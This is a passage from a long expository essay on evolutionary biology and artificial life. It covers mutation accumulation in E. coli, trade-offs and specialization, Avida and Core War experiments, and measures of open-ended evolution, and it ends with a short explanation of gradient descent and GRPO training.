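More populations had evolved high mutation rates by the later date, so the rows don't track the same groups of populations over time. Even so, after 50,000 generations, strains with an ordinary mutation rate had improved more often than they had declined. The widespread losses came late and mostly in strains with high mutation rates, as we would expect if mutation accumulation caused them.

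A rough calculation shows why this took so long. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) gives the ancestor's mutation rate as about one per thousand genomes per generation. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, so in any one lineage a given gene mutates about once in four million generations. At the highest rate that Leiby and Marx give for the fast-mutating populations, 0.06 per generation, it mutates about once in 70,000 generations. If growing on some food requires ten genes that have no other use, at that rate one of the ten mutates about every 7,000 generations, and many of these mutations do little damage.

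Leiby and Marx also found signs of functions that had only partly decayed. Random mutations often make proteins less stable, which matters less at lower temperatures. The bacteria had evolved at 37°C, but when Leiby and Marx tested them at 30°C, strains with high mutation rates improved relative to the ancestor in 98 comparisons and got worse in 37. Other strains improved about as often as they got worse. In 35 of the 61 cases where a fast-mutating strain had stopped growing on a food altogether, it grew again at 30°C.

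Two fast-mutating strains escaped the general decline. One had acquired its high mutation rate late, and the other was the cross-feeding S type, which probably still had a use for some of the abilities the others were losing.

These results overturn most of the evidence for pleiotropy as the main cause, but they don't rule it out. Leiby and Marx point out that different beneficial mutations could damage different abilities in each population, so pleiotropy need not produce parallel losses. The only sure test is to isolate single mutations. Ostrowski had already done this on a small scale by measuring the growth of 27 mutants on five sugars other than glucose. Each mutant carried a first beneficial mutation for growth on glucose. Most of the mutations affected growth on the other sugars, usually by improving it. Commenting on the new results in 2014, Cooper accepted that growth was the better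 measure and that the late losses came from an absence of selection. But Cooper still linked some early losses, such as reduced growth on maltose, to adaptation.

Cooper notes one reason to expect overlap to protect unused abilities in bacteria, as it did in Avida. Cells that eat only glucose must still make all their other components, and some of the reactions involved also help break down other foods. Leiby and Marx looked for a related effect by using a model of *E. coli*'s metabolism to estimate how much DNA each food required beyond what glucose did. This amount did not predict how far growth declined. They considered only cases where growth had already fallen, so they tested the size of a loss, whereas Ostrowski measured its probability. Their model also left out gene regulation, where some of the important mutations had occurred.

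### Why some redundancy persists

Serving as a backup is not enough to preserve a second copy of a useful function. Suppose that an organism dies without the 10-site function from the earlier example. If it has one copy, 95.1% of its offspring inherit that copy intact. If it has two, 99.8% inherit at least one working copy, so more of them survive. But the additional survivors have all lost one of the copies, and only 90.5% of offspring inherit both. Lineages with two copies therefore become rarer relative to lineages with one, and the ratio between them halves every 14 generations, just as it would if the second copy were useless.

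Selection can also remove a duplicate directly. *E. coli* has two genes for pyruvate kinase, an enzyme that helps break down sugar, and it needs only one of them to grow. Ostrowski explains that disabling one of these genes may save a molecule that the cell uses to take in glucose. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, mutations in that gene took over all 12 of Lenski's populations within 2,000 generations.

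A second copy can last if it does something that the first does not. It may share code with another useful function, as OR did with EQU, or the two copies may work under different conditions. A second copy can also last because the organism benefits from more of the product. In the simulation by Rocabert and colleagues, organisms kept several genes for the same enzyme because extra copies made more of the chemicals that the score rewarded, although cross-feeding types lost some of their redundancy. In Ostrowski's EQU-only world, a second piece of code for EQU could earn another reward each cycle, whereas under the usual rule of one reward per lifetime it would earn nothing.

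## Real trade-offs and apparent ones

A trade-off exists when some limit makes it impossible to improve one trait without worsening another, whatever mutations occur. Antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation improves one trait and worsens another, is easy to mistake for a trade-off but doesn't prove that one exists. A different mutation might improve the first trait without harming the second, or a later mutation might repair the damage.

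Biologists have a general reason to believe in such limits, because without them a single species could be best at everything. According to *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (Oikos, 2011), standard thinking on speciation, competition and much else rests on the assumption that no such "superspecies" can exist. The evidence for particular trade-offs is weaker. Draghi (2021) reports in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* that researchers have struggled to show that trade-offs explain why species use such a narrow range of habitats, and that a vigorous search for such trade-offs in plant-eating insects largely failed.

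### What a correlation can hide

A graph could plot every possible organism by its performance on two traits. An organism is on the Pareto front if no possible organism beats it on one trait without being worse on the other. Any organism behind the front could in principle improve on one trait without getting worse on the other. A trade-off is a property of the front, but researchers can usually measure only organisms that exist, and these may all lie well behind it. Many studies therefore look for a negative correlation between the two traits, which is a poor substitute for finding the front.

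Two traits can be negatively correlated even when there is no trade-off between them. Suppose every organism in an asexual population scores 1 on both traits. A mutation then raises the first trait to 1.1 in one lineage, and another raises the second trait to 1.1 in a different lineage. Among these mutants, those that score higher on one trait score lower on the other, but a genome with both mutations could score 1.1 on each. That genome hasn't appeared yet because asexual lineages can't combine their mutations. Biologists call competition between beneficial mutations in separate lineages clonal interference, and Draghi cites 2019 work by Gomez and colleagues showing that it can produce a false sign of a trade-off.

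A trade-off can also exist without a negative correlation. In 1986, the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained that this can happen because organisms differ in how many resources they have. Similarly, rich households often have both a larger house and a more expensive car than poor ones, even though money spent on the house can't be spent on the car.

Suppose each organism has a budget *R* and spends a share *B* of it on one trait and the rest on another. If the average share is one half, and budgets and shares vary independently, the covariance between the two amounts is

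$$\text{cov} = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{4} - \sigma_B^2\,(\mu_R^2 + \sigma_R^2)$$

where $\mu_R$ is the average budget, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of budgets and shares. Differences in budget push the covariance up, and differences in how organisms divide their budgets push it down. With an average budget of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the shares, the correlation depends on how unequal the budgets are:

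| Standard deviation of budgets | Correlation between the two traits |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | +0.35 |

Every organism in all three populations faces the same strict trade-off, because a unit used for one trait can't be used for the other. A researcher who measured only the traits would detect the trade-off in the first population, miss it in the second, and perhaps conclude from the third that the traits support each other.

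### When a trade-off favours generalists

The shape of a trade-off affects whether it favours generalists or specialists. In 1962 the ecologist Richard Levins introduced a way to work out which it favours. He plotted the fitness of every possible type in two environments, producing what biologists call the fitness set. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) explains that the downward-sloping part of its boundary represents the trade-off. Levins combined the fitness set with an "adaptive function", which describes how fitness in each environment contributes to the overall rate of reproduction.

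Let *a* and *b* be an organism's performance in the two environments, and suppose the best possible combinations satisfy

$$a^p + b^p = 1$$

A complete specialist scores 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, whatever the value of *p*. If organisms meet both environments equally often within a generation, we can compare types by adding *a* and *b*.

| *p* | Even split: score in each environment | Even split: total | Specialist: total |
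|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

When *p* is 2, the trade-off is weak and the front curves outwards. A specialist that gives up a little performance in its best environment gains a lot in the other, so generalists do best. When *p* is 0.5, the front curves inwards, and an organism that divides its effort is poor at both tasks.

The second ingredient, the adaptive function, can reverse this result. Suppose the whole population meets one environment in one generation and the other in the next. Long-term growth then depends on the product of the two scores instead of their sum. The specialist's product is 0, because it leaves no offspring in its first bad generation, while the even split's product is still above 0 when *p* is 0.5. So a strong trade-off alone doesn't guarantee specialists. Levins's method also doesn't show that two kinds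 of specialist will coexist, since that also requires rare types to have an advantage.

### Putting the trade-off in by hand

Researchers can't easily make a trade-off stronger or weaker in Avida, because it depends on how evolved programs happen to work. Østman, Lin and Adami (2013), in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, therefore built a simpler model in which they could set its strength directly. Their organisms have no genetic code, only nine numbers between 0 and 1, which give the organism's affinity for each of nine resources. Fitness is

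$$F = \frac{\sum_k c_k s_k}{1 + \sigma_1 \sum_k c_k + \sigma_2 n}$$

where $c_k$ is the affinity for resource *k*, and $s_k$ rises from 0 towards 1 as that resource becomes more plentiful. The organism uses *n* resources. The denominator is the trade-off. It charges $\sigma_1$ for each unit of affinity and $\sigma_2$ for each resource used, so adding a resource reduces what the organism gets from all the others.

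Østman and colleagues ran populations of 1,000 organisms, then switched mutation off and counted the types that could not displace one another. The table shows the average counts for a moderate trade-off ($\sigma_1 = 1$, $\sigma_2 = 0.1$) and a severe one ($\sigma_1 = 10$, $\sigma_2 = 1$). The runs in the last column excluded a kind of mutation that eliminates an affinity in one step.

| Resource inflow per organism | Types, moderate cost | Types, severe cost | Types, severe cost, no wipe-out mutations |
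|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 4.20 | 7.25 | 1.95 |
| 0.001 | 4.25 | 8.85 | 2.50 |
| 0.0001 | 4.40 | 8.90 | 2.65 |

When resources were scarce and the cost was severe, almost every resource had its own specialist. With no cost, about two types remained on average, but only because drift is slow. In much longer runs, a single type replaced the rest. At high inflow, abundance removed the advantage of being rare, as it had in the experiments by Chow and colleagues. Diversity in those experiments also fell at very low inflow, because Avida's organisms could live on a basic allowance. In this study there was no such allowance, and because the population size was fixed, only relative fitness mattered. When the team let the population size vary, too little inflow led to extinction.

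The formula shows why specialization requires both scarcity and a penalty for affinity. Under the severe penalty, a specialist with full affinity for one resource has a fitness of *s*/12. Full affinity for a second resource would raise the denominator to 23, so it increases fitness only if the second resource contributes at least 92% as much as the first. If other organisms have depleted it below that level, using it lowers fitness. Without the penalty, using even a nearly exhausted resource would raise fitness.

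But when all nine resources are equally plentiful, the same formula gives an organism with full affinity for all of them a fitness of 9*s*/100, about 8% more than the specialist's. So the trade-off does not make specialists the best possible design. Populations fail to reach the full generalist partly because 70% of the model's mutations reduce an affinity to zero. The team chose this figure because breaking a function is usually easier than building one. Without such mutations, the number of types fell from nearly nine to between two and three. The team therefore built two things into the model that favour specialists, the trade-off and the destructive mutations. The results show what follows if organisms face a trade-off like this one, but not whether any real organism does.

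### Specialists without a trade-off

Draghi points out another limitation of Levins's method. Most models based on it treat evolution as movement along the front, as if the population had already reached it. A population that is poor in both environments could improve in both, and the outcome may then depend on how quickly it improves in each.

Draghi simulated populations of 10,000 organisms in a world with two environments, A and B. Performance in each environment depended on a separate set of 100 genes, and a good variant of any gene improved performance in its environment by 1%. No gene affected both environments, so an organism could reach the maximum score of 1 in both. Every population started at about 0.5 in each. The only built-in difference between the environments was that organisms encountered A three times as often as B.

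A further gene set the probability that an organism would reject B and keep searching, but each search carried a risk of death. If organisms encounter B with probability *q* and a search kills them with probability *d*, avoiding B pays when

$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} > \frac{1 - q(1-d)}{(1-q)(1-d)}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are performance in the two environments. In the main simulations *q* and *d* were both 0.25, so an organism had to perform at least 44% better in A before avoiding B was worthwhile. At the start the ratio was 1, and avoiding B was a mistake.

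All 400 populations evolved to avoid B when the genes for A and B could not recombine, compared with 204 of 400 when they recombined freely. Organisms use A three times as often as B, so a mutation that helps in A raises overall fitness by about three times as much as an equally good mutation for B, and performance in A improves faster. Without recombination, clonal interference widens the gap, since a lineage with a new improvement for B tends to lose to lineages with improvements for A. Once the ratio of performance in A to performance in B passes the threshold, selection favours organisms that avoid B. Because these organisms rarely meet B, harmful mutations accumulate in their genes for it, which widens the gap further.

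Draghi ran 28,000 populations with different recombination rates and frequencies of B. By generation 200,000, more than 99% were clearly specialist or clearly generalist. None of these had switched by generation 400,000, even though specializing was the less fit strategy. Under the main settings, a perfect generalist has a fitness of 1, while an organism that performs perfectly in A but always rejects B has an expected fitness of 0.92, because some such organisms die while searching.

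Draghi wrote the rules without a trade-off between A and B, but to an outside observer these populations would look like clear evidence for one, because they improved in A and some ended up worse in B than they had started. Specialisation does depend on the rules, since the organisms could evolve to avoid B but never A, and they began far from their best in both. When Draghi made crowding in A reduce reproduction, populations specialised less readily, but they still did so when B was rare enough.

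### Pulling linked functions apart

In Avida nobody writes the trade-offs between functions directly, so researchers have to test experimentally whether two functions can change independently. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) studied some organisms in which every instruction needed for OR was also necessary for EQU. To test whether selection could separate the functions, they took two such ancestors and rewarded one function while either ignoring or punishing the other. Punished organisms lost processor time each time they performed the function. The table shows how many of 100 populations lost the unrewarded function under each condition.

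| Ancestor | Rewarded function | Other function | Lost when ignored | Lost when punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| 1 | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | EQU | OR | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
| 2 | AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

The first two rows show that a single experiment can misleadingly suggest a trade-off. When the team rewarded only OR, the first ancestor's descendants went from performing it once per reproductive cycle to about 118 times, and all of them lost EQU. When the team rewarded only EQU, both functions increased, with OR rising to an average of 21 times per cycle. The results differed because of the shared code, in which mutations could destroy EQU without affecting OR, but not the other way round.

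Nor did OR have to accompany EQU. Once performing OR carried a penalty, every population lost it and kept EQU.

AND was harder to remove. It survived the punishment in 53 of the 100 populations, although the other 47 show that EQU was possible without AND. Ostrowski and colleagues examined the step at which 46 of these populations first lost AND. In 44 of them, the change involved one or two of the same four places in the genome. In 27, it took two mutations at once, nearly 12 times the proportion expected by chance. Evidently, few mutations could remove AND without damaging something more important.

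The size of the penalty may also have mattered. An organism gained 5 units each time it performed EQU, but lost 3 each time it performed OR and 2 each time it performed AND. If it performed EQU and the punished function equally often, eliminating OR was worth losing up to 60% of its EQU output, but eliminating AND was worth losing only up to 40%. Some mutations that reduced EQU output would therefore have been beneficial if they eliminated OR but harmful if they eliminated AND.

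Unexpectedly, populations also performed EQU more often when AND was punished, averaging about 343 times per cycle compared with 261 where AND was ignored. When the team moved these organisms into the world that rewarded only EQU, they were fitter than the organisms that had evolved there. Of the 46 steps that removed AND, 32 would have been harmful in the EQU-only world and only 5 beneficial. Most populations there could not take the first step towards the better design because selection removed the organisms that took it, so the level of EQU that looked like a maximum was only the highest they could easily reach.

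### What an exchange of functions costs

Organisms usually lost other functions when they gained EQU, but those functions could coexist with it, since Chow's five generalists could each perform all nine functions. Walker describes a population in which the mutation that produced EQU destroyed NOT and NOR, and the next mutation in the lineage restored NOR.

Walker also studied cases where an organism lost a function without gaining another. Such a loss came immediately before EQU in 42 of the 167 lineages that evolved it with limited resources, but in only 3 of 67 lineages with unlimited resources. This suggests that scarcity helps by letting lineages pass through a temporary loss. To test this, Walker repeated the experiment and sterilised every newborn that had lost a function without gaining one.

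| Resources | Populations evolving EQU, losses allowed | Populations evolving EQU, losses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 167 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Unlimited | 67 of 200 | 55 of 200 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The losses were common on the way to EQU, but the experiment gave no clear evidence that they helped. Nobody could have learned this from records of the lineages alone, however detailed.

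But an exchange, in which one mutation destroys a function and creates another, could be beneficial with limited resources and harmful with unlimited ones. All 167 mutations that produced EQU in the limited-resource world were beneficial when they occurred. Walker calculated that with unlimited resources 41 of them would have been harmful and 9 neutral, because the functions they destroyed would still have earned their full reward.

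Walker's tests with altered rewards, which kept resources unlimited, show how much this mattered. When the reward for EQU was large enough to outweigh the loss of all eight other functions, 100 of 200 populations evolved it, up from 67. When exchanging simpler functions for a harder one always increased the total reward, 136 did, still fewer than the 167 with limited resources.

Rewards determine whether losing one function to gain another is a net benefit, but not which combinations of functions a genome can perform. A trade-off exists only when no organism could have both the old ability and the new one. A population may also lose an ability because keeping it brings too little benefit, or because the available mutations happen to break it.

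### Selecting for both traits at once

These results suggest a more direct test. If a trade-off is supposed to stop organisms from being good at two things, researchers can select for both and see how well a population does at each. They also need populations selected for each trait alone, to show what specialists can achieve. If the population selected for both matches the specialists on both traits, the supposed limit does not hold over that range.

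Biologists have run experiments of this kind on vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Draghi reports that in repeated experiments the virus could adapt to several types of host cell at once with no evident trade-off, even though it adapts differently to different types.

Success in such a test does not rule out a real trade-off, because a population far behind the front can improve in both traits for a long time before it meets a limit. Draghi cites an experiment on *E. coli* in which trade-offs appeared only late in adaptation, so a short test could have missed them.

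Failure is harder to interpret. Draghi's populations could have become good in both environments, but without recombination all 400 failed to do so in the main simulations. Researchers can make a failure more informative by rewarding the two traits equally, allowing recombination and starting from several different ancestors. They can also change the rewards temporarily, since a period of punishing AND led some of Ostrowski's populations to designs that were otherwise hard to reach. If every attempt stops at the same boundary, a trade-off becomes a good explanation, especially if researchers can identify the cause, such as a fixed energy budget.

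The experiments by Ostrowski and colleagues don't settle whether performing AND limits how often an organism can perform EQU. The populations punished for performing AND reached the highest levels of EQU, so it may. But losing AND may only have made it easier to evolve a better program, to which evolution could later have added AND again. None of their worlds rewarded both functions. One test would be to take the organisms that performed EQU most often, reward them for AND as well, and see whether they could regain it without performing EQU less.

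## Separating adaptation from chance and from the designer's choices

An adaptation is a trait that spread or persisted because it helped organisms reproduce. But drift can also spread a useless trait, and selection can preserve a trait merely because it shares code with a useful one. For example, when Ostrowski and colleagues rewarded Avida populations only for performing the logic function EQU, selection also preserved the function OR because it shared code with EQU.

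### Four checks

Repeating an experiment with different random seeds helps show whether a result depended on one lucky run, which is why Lenski and colleagues ran their EQU experiments so many times. But agreement between runs doesn't prove adaptation, because the runs also share their sources of mutation. Shared sources of mutation are partly why all of Lenski's bacterial populations lost the ability to use ribose. Shared code can also produce agreement, as in the OR experiment, where almost every population kept the function although it earned no reward.

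A more direct test is a knockout, in which the researcher disables a trait and measures fitness again. If fitness stays the same, the trait isn't helping now, unless the organism has a backup. If fitness falls, the disabled code matters, but the trait itself may not. For example, disabling the code for OR would also have destroyed EQU, so the knockout alone would make OR look like an important adaptation.

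Transplants test whether a trait suits a particular environment. Organisms adapted to local conditions should lose some of their advantage when moved, while organisms that are simply better at copying themselves should keep it. Rocabert and colleagues used a transplant to show that seasons helped maintain their cross-feeding pairs. The informative test for OR was a switch to a world that penalized it, where populations lost OR and kept EQU.

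The fourth check is a neutral shadow, a second population that copies the timing of births and deaths from the original run but has no selection. Any pattern that also appears in the shadow needs no adaptive explanation. The EcoSim runs without selection were a rougher control because they also lacked feeding and hunting. Copying the births and deaths partly avoids this problem.

None of these checks rules out the designer's choices as the cause of a result, because a rule that favours one outcome will favour it in every replicate. The only way to test for this is to change the rules, as Østman and colleagues did when they removed the most destructive mutations from their model and found that it lost most of its diversity.

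Researchers also influence the result by deciding what counts as an individual. *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (Misra, 2009) describes a soup containing the strings 00101 (twice), 10101, 010, 0100 and 10100. One observer might count six individuals, while another might count three by treating strings with the same first three digits as parts of one individual. The two observers could disagree about what has reproduced or mutated, and Misra warns that arbitrary definitions can produce false evidence of evolution.

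### Counting what persists

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, built a neutral shadow for Echo, a model by computer scientist John Holland. Echo's agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters that they inherit. Whenever an agent was born in Echo, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduced, with the same mutation rate. Deaths in the shadow also matched the timing of deaths in Echo. Shadow creatures had no location, ate nothing and never interacted, so a genotype could last a long time only by luck.

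The team then gave each genotype a counter that rose by one for every time step in which the genotype existed. If *D* genotypes are present and genotype *i* has reached a count of $a_i$, the mean activity and the new activity are

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i a_i \qquad\qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{a_0 \le a_i \le a_1} a_i$$

The shadow determines $a_0$, the age beyond which a genotype's survival is more likely due to selection than to chance. The upper limit $a_1$ is only slightly higher, so new activity identifies genotypes that have just passed $a_0$.

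Suppose genotypes in the shadow rarely last more than 50 steps, and the researchers choose limits of 50 and 70. A population contains five genotypes, and during the next 100 steps no new ones appear and none die out.

| Time step | Ages of the genotypes | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400, 120, 60, 15, 5 | 120 | 60 / 5 = 12 |
| 1,100 | 500, 220, 160, 115, 105 | 220 | 0 |

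Mean activity has almost doubled although evolution has stopped. New activity has fallen to zero, which is why the method needs both numbers.

Bedau and colleagues used these statistics to define three classes of evolution. In the lowest class, mean and new activity are both zero. In the middle class, new adaptations keep arriving, but the number of types and mean activity stay within limits. In the highest class, new adaptations keep arriving and the number of types grows without limit. They placed the fossil record in the highest class and concluded that Echo lacked the fossil record's unbounded growth.

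The team tested Echo more strictly than the fossil record. In Echo the components were genotypes, and the team used the shadow to screen out lucky ones. In the fossil record the components were whole families of species, and the team assumed, plausibly, that any family successful enough to leave fossils must have been well adapted.

### Open-ended evolution

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism. The highest of the three classes was an early attempt to measure it. Alastair Channon later reported unbounded activity in Geb, the world of agents that fight and mate, and added classes for systems in which mean activity grows without limit.

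In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues wrote that it was relatively easy to build a system that reached the top class without being open-ended in the sense anyone had intended. One reason, shown in the table, is that a genotype that selection keeps unchanged goes on adding to mean activity forever. Channon had proposed using the median instead, which helps when one old genotype lives among many new ones. It fails when most of the population is stable, as in the example, where the median also rises from 60 to 160.

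Dolson and colleagues therefore replaced the classes with four separate measurements: change, novelty, complexity and ecology (the diversity of coexisting types). Novelty requires change, and neither complexity nor diversity can grow indefinitely without novelty. For example, a population that alternates between the same two types keeps changing but produces nothing novel after the first switch.

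MODES also replaces the shadow, which is hard to build because the researcher must find every point at which selection acts. Instead, it counts a type only if that type still has living descendants a set number of generations later. This filter removes most short-lived mutants, but some lineages persist through drift alone, so the filter gives weaker evidence of adaptation than a good shadow would.

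MODES is most useful for comparing versions of the same system. The artificial life researcher Lisa Soros used an early form of it on Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that must find a matching patch of colour before they can reproduce. A circle that has settled becomes part of the environment for later ones. Soros removed three features in turn: the requirement to find a match, the creation of new places to match, and the circles' control over where they settled. According to Dolson and colleagues, Soros found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depended on all three.

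Dolson's team also applied the four headings to Lenski's bacteria. After more than 60,000 generations, the populations were still changing and producing novelty, and several contained types whose success depended on their rarity. Complexity was harder to judge. The team also reported a consensus that nobody was close to building a fully open-ended artificial system.

A more modest aim is to detect whether adaptive evolution is happening at all. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) criticised activity statistics for this purpose and proposed a measure called Fitness Transmission, which needs only a record of who descended from whom. Miconi defined an organism's fitness as its number of grandchildren and looked for signs that fitness was inherited. The measure was used to detect the start of adaptive evolution among creatures living freely on a small simulated planet. A positive result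 would show that selection is acting on heritable differences, but not that evolution will keep producing anything new.

### Why complexity often stops growing

The main objection to expecting much from a minimal objective is that most runs level off. Taylor wrote in 2004 that no synthetic system, in software or in test tubes, had kept producing innovations or increased in complexity without limit. Some populations became simpler. Tierra's genomes shrank, and so did those of the Avida populations that could earn a reward only for EQU.

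These results are less surprising if complexity has no general advantage. When selection favours whatever reproduces fastest, an extra part helps only if it speeds up reproduction more than copying it slows reproduction down. Average complexity can still rise even if nothing favours it, because a lineage that starts near the minimum has little room to become simpler. Biologists call this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven one, in which lineages tend to move in one direction wherever they start. Miconi argues that the growth of complexity over the history of life is a passive trend.

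In Taylor's own model, organisms alter the conditions around them. They began with one gene, the smallest number allowed, so even random gains and losses would have tended to raise the average number of genes. He therefore ran one set of controls in which organisms had no effect on their surroundings, and another in which the surroundings were more complicated but fixed. He concluded from these comparisons that the organisms' effects on one another were actively driving the increase.

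Even so, the number of genes was the only one of his measures still growing after 5,000 time steps. The number of distinct genotypes settled at around 9,000 after about 1,000 steps, and could never have exceeded the population of about 21,500. Diversity can't grow without limit in any finite computer, so a claim of unbounded evolution can only mean that growth had not stopped when the run ended.

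### Complexity by subtraction

Evolution may still be making improvements when complexity falls. In *Complexity by Subtraction*, McShea and Hordijk (2013) propose that some complex, useful structures begin with too many parts, and that selection then removes the excess. They define complexity as the number of different kinds of part, regardless of what the parts do. They argue that complexity in this sense can rise without selection for it, because parts that vary independently tend to become different from one another.

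Their clearest evidence comes from cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells that all follow the same simple rule. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and the colours of the three cells on each side. The task is for the whole row to turn black if most cells started black, and white otherwise. This is hard because each cell updates using only the colours near it, but the correct answer depends on the whole row.

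An evolutionary program started with rules made of random bits and scored each by how often it gave the right answer. The successful rules first divided the row into black, white and checkerboard regions. The boundaries between regions then moved and collided until one colour remained. McShea and Hordijk compared three rules from the run that produced the best solution, measuring each boundary's maximum width and the number of steps before its pattern repeated.

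| Boundary | Generation 16 | Generation 18 | Generation 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 5 cells, 3 steps | 4 cells, 1 step | 4 cells, 1 step |
| Black to checkerboard | 6 cells, 2 steps | 1 cell, 1 step | 1 cell, 1 step |
| Checkerboard to white | 11 cells, 4 steps | 7 cells, 2 steps | 1 cell, 1 step |

The simpler boundaries worked better because they interfered with one another less. In one kind of collision, a third boundary had to be at least seven cells away to avoid disturbing the result under the earliest rule, but only four under the latest. The task never changed and the later rules scored higher, so there is a good case that selection favoured the simplification. Boundaries also became simpler in a second task, in which the whole row had to flash in unison.

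The pair's biological example is the skull, which lost bones as fish evolved into mammals. Fewer joints make a skull more rigid, which helps with chewing, but the cause of the bone loss is less certain because the demands on skulls may have changed over hundreds of millions of years. Another study found that the remaining bones became more connected as their number fell, so skulls became simpler by one measure and more complex by another.

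It is unclear how common this route is. The cellular automata started from random rules, which supplied plenty of disorder to remove, whereas Avida's organisms start from a simple ancestor. In the lineage that Lenski's team studied most closely, evolution had added most of the instructions that EQU needed, which looks much more like building up than paring down. Subtraction also can't continue indefinitely. It explains how selection might reach a good design that is still fairly complex, but not how complexity could keep growing.

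### Novelty as a network measures it

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the judgement of what counts as new. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, they used CLIP, a neural network trained on a large collection of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and images that people find similar tend to get similar lists. They took pictures of a simulation as it ran and used CLIP to compare each one with every earlier picture. The score is the average, over time, of each picture's similarity to its closest earlier picture, so a low score means the simulation keeps looking different from its past.

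Researchers scored all 262,144 rules in a family of two-dimensional cellular automata that includes Conway's Game of Life, which is known for its intricate moving patterns. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is reassuring, although as many as 13,000 or so other rules may have scored higher. The researchers did not run this search on Boids, which simulates flocking, or on Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, because early trials suggested that novelty was hard to sustain in either.

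The choice of observer affects the result. When Kumar and colleagues searched for novelty by comparing raw pixels, they found a rule whose images stopped changing much in CLIP's representation. They accept that the subjective part of open-endedness in their measure depends on the network that represents the images. More importantly for adaptation, these automata need no population, inheritance or selection to score well, so a good score isn't evidence of evolution. The search finds worlds that stay visually interesting, and these may be good places to look for evolution.

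*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, Ω, for networks of on-off switches, which can fall into repeating cycles of states. Ω is zero if the network only ever has one such cycle, and it grows with the number of different cycles and how long each one lasts. It distinguishes continuing change from settling down, but a separate test would be needed to show that the change was adaptive.

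### Programs that converge

Competition is often proposed as a way to keep evolution going, because each improvement by one side creates a new problem for the other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in Core War, the game that inspired some of the first digital organisms. Programs called warriors share one memory, and each tries to make the others crash. The team had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise the warriors instead of relying on random mutation.

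The team first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie with 96% of the human ones, but each had adapted to its own opponent, and on average a single warrior managed only 28%. The team then evolved warriors in rounds, where each new champion had to fight the earlier champions. They did this 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors.

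Over the rounds, champions beat or tied with more of these unfamiliar opponents. Champions from the 96 runs also became more alike in their results against each opponent, but not in their code. The team compares this to the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately and serve a similar function by different means.

The convergence counts against expecting diversity wherever there is competition, but Kumar and colleagues describe it as weak. It didn't occur in each run and showed up only when they combined many runs. The measure may also exaggerate how alike the warriors were. Two warriors that beat almost every opponent will have similar results even if one wins by copying itself around the memory and the other by overwriting its opponents.

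The experiment's design also caused some of the slowing within each run. Adding a tenth opponent changes the challenge less than adding a second, so later champions are under less pressure to differ from earlier ones. But when champions faced up to ten predecessors instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77%. Without the older opponents, a run can keep changing while it revisits old strategies.

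Runs can converge with one another even if each contains diversity. Chow's communities contained several species that could each recover from rarity, whereas this experiment passed on only one champion from each round and had no resources for different types to divide. The designers had to maintain variety within a round, which they did by having the algorithm store the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. When the team removed this protection, the search produced worse warriors.

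A version of the neutral shadow could help identify the cause of the convergence. The language model would revise warriors for the same number of rounds, but the program would pick each champion at random. If the champions' results still became more alike, the model's programming habits would be a better explanation than competition.

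## Whether trained neural networks show the same effects

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Before training, most weights are random. Gradient descent changes them in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error and calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves all the weights at once in the direction that reduces the error:

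$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here *θ* is the list of weights, *L* is the error and *η* is the step size. The gradient, ∇*L*, lists the slope of the error for each weight. If a weight has a slope of 2 and the step size is 0.01, the program lowers that weight by 0.02.

Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection (pre-training), then to do particular tasks (fine-tuning). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

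### What ordinary training lacks

Ordinary training uses a single network rather than a population. GRPO's group of answers slightly resembles a population, because each answer's score depends on the others. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets +2.65 after GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. If six are right, each of those six gets only +0.58. But this doesn't preserve variety, because a single wrong answer among seven right ones gets −2.65.

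Training rewards a model's thousandth correct answer as much as its first, just as the original Avida experiments kept the full reward for EQU. But the network's error shrinks as it learns. Once some weights have corrected a mistake, the others have little left to correct.

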